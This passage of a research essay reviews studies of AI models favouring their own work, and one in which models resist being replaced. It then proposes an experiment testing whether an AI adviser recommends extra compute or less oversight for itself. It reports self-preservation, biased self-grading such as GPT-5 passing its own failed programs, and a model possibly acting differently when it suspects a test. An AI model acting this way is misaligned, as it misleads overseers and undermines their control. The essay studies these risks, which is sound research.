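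This is good evidence that identity can change advice, at least for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now old models. It may be harder to give a false identity to newer models that know their own names without being told. A hospital that adopts a GPT chatbot also gives GPT more work, but the model only had to rate a product that somebody else had proposed, rather than come up with a plan itself.

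### Recognition, familiar text and shared mistakes

Developers often use a language model to grade the answers of other models, and sometimes its own. The judge usually isn't told which model wrote each answer, so any favouritism must come from something else. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng suggested in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that judges recognise their own writing. They found that models better at identifying their own text also favoured it more.

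Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, thought that familiarity was enough to explain why models favour their own text. They had models choose between pairs of chatbot answers that people had already compared. When people preferred GPT-4's own answer, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time, but when they preferred the other answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. The team then looked at perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a model to predict. Most of the models favoured more predictable answers more than people did, and it made little difference whether they had written those answers themselves. A model's own text is usually the easiest for it to predict, so it could favour that text without recognising it. However, the team couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, which had the strongest bias.

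A reader of a forum post about the paper by Panickssery and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation. To grade an answer, a judge has to answer the question itself and compare the results. Two copies of one model are likely to reach the same result, so a judge will tend to mark its own answers correct, as would a person who graded her own exam without knowing whose it was.

A judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared judges' preferences with those of a panel of three other models. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own answers to a rival's 52.3% of the time, but the panel preferred them 54.5% of the time, so the judge's slight preference need not be bias. The smallest Qwen model, by contrast, favoured its own answers by 41.7 percentage points more than the panel did. Rewriting both sides' answers in one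 style reduced the bias of another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, from 18.7 points to 7.2, so some of that bias came from writing style.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided most disputes about quality by using tasks that a computer can check. Twelve models wrote programs and then judged whether each program, including their own, would pass particular tests. The team looked only at tests that a program had failed and calculated:

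self-preference ratio = (share of its own failures that a judge passes) ÷ (average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of its own failed programs but only 1.9% of those from unrelated models, a ratio of about 20, where 1 means no self-preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.78. The largest Qwen model had a ratio of 0.83, so it wrongly passed its own failed programs slightly less often than those from unrelated models. GPT-5's mistakes were probably subtler than other models', but when programs were grouped by how hard they were to judge, its ratio was still between 7 and 15 in most groups.

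Pombal and colleagues then tested both older explanations on the nine judges with public weights. If familiarity explained the bias, the bias should disappear when a judge's own programs are compared with other programs that are equally familiar to it. Among the most familiar quarter of programs, the ratio was still 1.48 (uncertainty range 1.10 to 2.61). Few of the judges' own programs were in the less familiar quarters, so the results there are unreliable.

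Recognition made a larger difference. The team asked each judge whether it had written each program. Among the programs a judge had written, the ratio was 1.88 for those it claimed and 0.72 for those it did not. The gap was smaller for medical advice (1.01 against 0.78) and within the margin of error for simple writing instructions (1.16 against 1.09).

These results count against familiarity as the whole explanation, but they don't show that recognition causes the bias. A judge that sees nothing wrong with a program might be more willing to claim it. Bai and colleagues found something similar when models credited good writing to famous systems. A model could also produce both the bias and the recognition by repeating its own mistakes. It may misread a programming problem, write code for the wrong one, and misread the problem the same way when it judges the code later. It may then pass the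 code and correctly guess that it wrote it. Grouping programs by how hard they are for all twelve judges would not remove a mistake that one model makes consistently. GPT-5, which had by far the largest ratio, was also not among the nine judges in the recognition test.

### The same work under two labels

Experiments can avoid these problems by telling judges who wrote something instead of waiting for them to recognise it. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, did this with ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Each model made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients, such as an event or a setting, from a list of 200. No model wrote a story, so the judges had no writing style to recognise. The selections still differed enough between models for a simple program to identify the model behind a selection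 about half the time, compared with 10% by chance.

The judges first rated the selections without labels, using a seven-point scale for criteria such as originality and coherence. Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average ratings. The difference disappeared once the team adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges whose ratings barely distinguished between selections. On every criterion, at least 81% of those two judges' ratings fell on two neighbouring scores.

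The team then paired selections that a judge had rated about equally, one made by the judge itself and one by another model. They showed the judge each selection twice, once labelled "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". The label "your own selection" raised the average rating by 0.43 points. The selection's true source changed the rating by only 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

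All ten judges rated work higher when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's. Compared with their ratings of unlabelled work, six raised scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores under the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them under the "other" label. So part of the apparent self-preference is a penalty for work attributed to other language models.

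The labels don't name any model, so a name's reputation can't affect the results, and the judge doesn't need to know which model it is. "Your own" only marks the work as the judge's, much like the line "you are the advising system" in the worked example.

Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals, which are closer to the advice an oracle might give. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised overall ratings by 0.20 and novelty ratings by 0.24, but lowered feasibility ratings by 0.12. A model may therefore favour a plan it takes to be its own even while rating it less likely to work. The experiments were all in English, and the team did not check the story ratings against human ones. Most judges outside a laboratory receive no such labels.

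### From ratings to resource plans

Together, the experiments with names and labels are good evidence that self-identification can cause favouritism. The studies of unlabelled work show that a model can also favour its own answers for reasons that may not involve self-knowledge, such as shared mistakes. Neither result settles whether an oracle needs self-knowledge to recommend its own upgrade.

In the experiments with names and labels, the researchers deliberately kept merit equal. The two security products differed only in the model they used, so an impartial adviser had no reason to prefer either. In the worked example, the plans differ in merit, and the upgrade wins because it gives the laboratory a better chance of finding a drug. Finding that identity breaks ties therefore does not show whether merit alone could lead an oracle to recommend the upgrade.

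The ratings are slight evidence that a model could favour itself even when it doesn't know who it is. GPT-4o rated the GPT security product 5.74 out of 7 under its own name and 5.60 when it was told it was Gemini. But the team did not include a bad product for comparison, so GPT-4o may just rate products generously.

In the study closest to the worked example, *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked models to decide whether to replace one AI system with another. In one version the model was the system in use, and in another it was the proposed successor. The facts were the same in both, so a model that changed its verdict with its role was being inconsistent. In a third version, the model was an outsider comparing two other systems.

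When judging as outsiders, all the models could tell better systems from worse ones, though they often kept the old system when the new one was only slightly better, which is reasonable because switching has costs. When they played the successor, their decisions were close to the outsider's. The models with the strongest bias differed from the outsider mainly when they played the system in use and resisted being replaced.

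This design varies both the model's role and the strength of the case for change, which is most of what a test of the oracle would need. But it tests decisions about whether to keep a system in use, not whether to upgrade it. A model might resist replacement because it identifies with the current system, yet base its advice on how much compute to buy only on the figures. *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* (2026) examines a related question, whether models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promote themselves when users ask which model to use. As of October 2026, no one seems to have published an experiment in which models write plans that could give an adviser compute or autonomy, and only some are told that they are the adviser.

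### An experiment that would test the oracle

Such an experiment could use a project file like the one in the worked example, with the same $11 million budget and option to drop the scientists' sign-off. The model would read the file and recommend the plan most likely to produce a working drug.

In some runs, the researchers would state in the instructions that the model is the adviser. In others, they would state that the adviser is a rival company's model, and in the rest they would not mention the adviser's identity. The file would always call the adviser by the same invented product name, so that a real product's reputation could not affect the answer.

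They would also vary how useful extra compute is. With the exponents 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 from the worked example, the best purchases are nothing, $1 million, $3 million and $5 million. For autonomy, they would set the risk that unreviewed work ruins the project at either 10% or 30%. At all four levels of usefulness, the laboratory should drop sign-off at 10% risk and keep it at 30%. This makes 24 versions of the file. With 240 runs of each, as in the study by Lehr and colleagues, the experiment would need 5,760 queries per model.

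The file should give the adviser's past results with different amounts of compute, including some ordinary variation, rather than the formula. A capable model would use the formula to calculate the answer and might have no room to show a bias. The risk of ruin should come from this adviser's own record, so that a model that learns it is the adviser has no good reason to revise that risk.

The table shows how much compute, in millions of dollars, each hypothesis predicts the model will recommend. The first figure is for useless compute and the second is for compute with an exponent of 0.5.

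| Hypothesis | Identity not mentioned | Model is the adviser | Rival is the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model plans only for the laboratory's goal | 0, then 3 | 0, then 3 | 0, then 3 |
| A model must know it is the adviser to recommend the upgrade | 0, then 0 | 0, then 3 | 0, then 0 |
| The model plans for the laboratory but favours itself | 0, then 3 | more than 0, then more than 3 | 0, then 3 or less |
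| The model has learned to recommend AI whatever the figures | the same sum both times | the same sum both times | the same sum both times |

Real results would be less tidy, because a model working from scattered figures won't find the best purchase exactly. The important result is how the purchase changes between versions. Some runs could also swap the labels of the adviser and the screening robots to detect a learned preference for AI.

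The predictions for autonomy are similar. A model that plans only for the laboratory will recommend dropping sign-off when the risk is 10% and keeping it when the risk is 30%, whoever the adviser is. A model that favours itself might recommend dropping sign-off at 30% when it is the adviser, but not when a rival is the adviser. Training may also have made some models cautious about AI systems acting without approval, and these would recommend keeping sign-off even at 10%, both for themselves and for rivals.

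When the file doesn't identify the adviser, the model might guess that it is the adviser, since the laboratory is asking it for advice. The researchers could check this by giving the model the same file in a separate conversation and asking who the adviser is. The runs with a rival avoid this problem. In those runs, a model that accepts that the rival is the adviser might still recommend $3 million of compute for the rival when compute is useful and none when it is useless. Its reason couldn't be that it thinks the chips are for itself. If it also recommends the same purchase when it doesn't know that it is the adviser, the case would match that of the analyst and Department F.

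On present evidence, a mixture of planning and favouritism seems the most likely result. The models in the replacement study judged well as outsiders, and all ten of Chae and colleagues' judges judged work more favourably when it was labelled as their own. But the effect could also be reversed, because a model that suspects researchers are testing it for self-interest might recommend less compute for itself than the figures support when it knows it is the adviser, and recommend the full $3 million for a rival.
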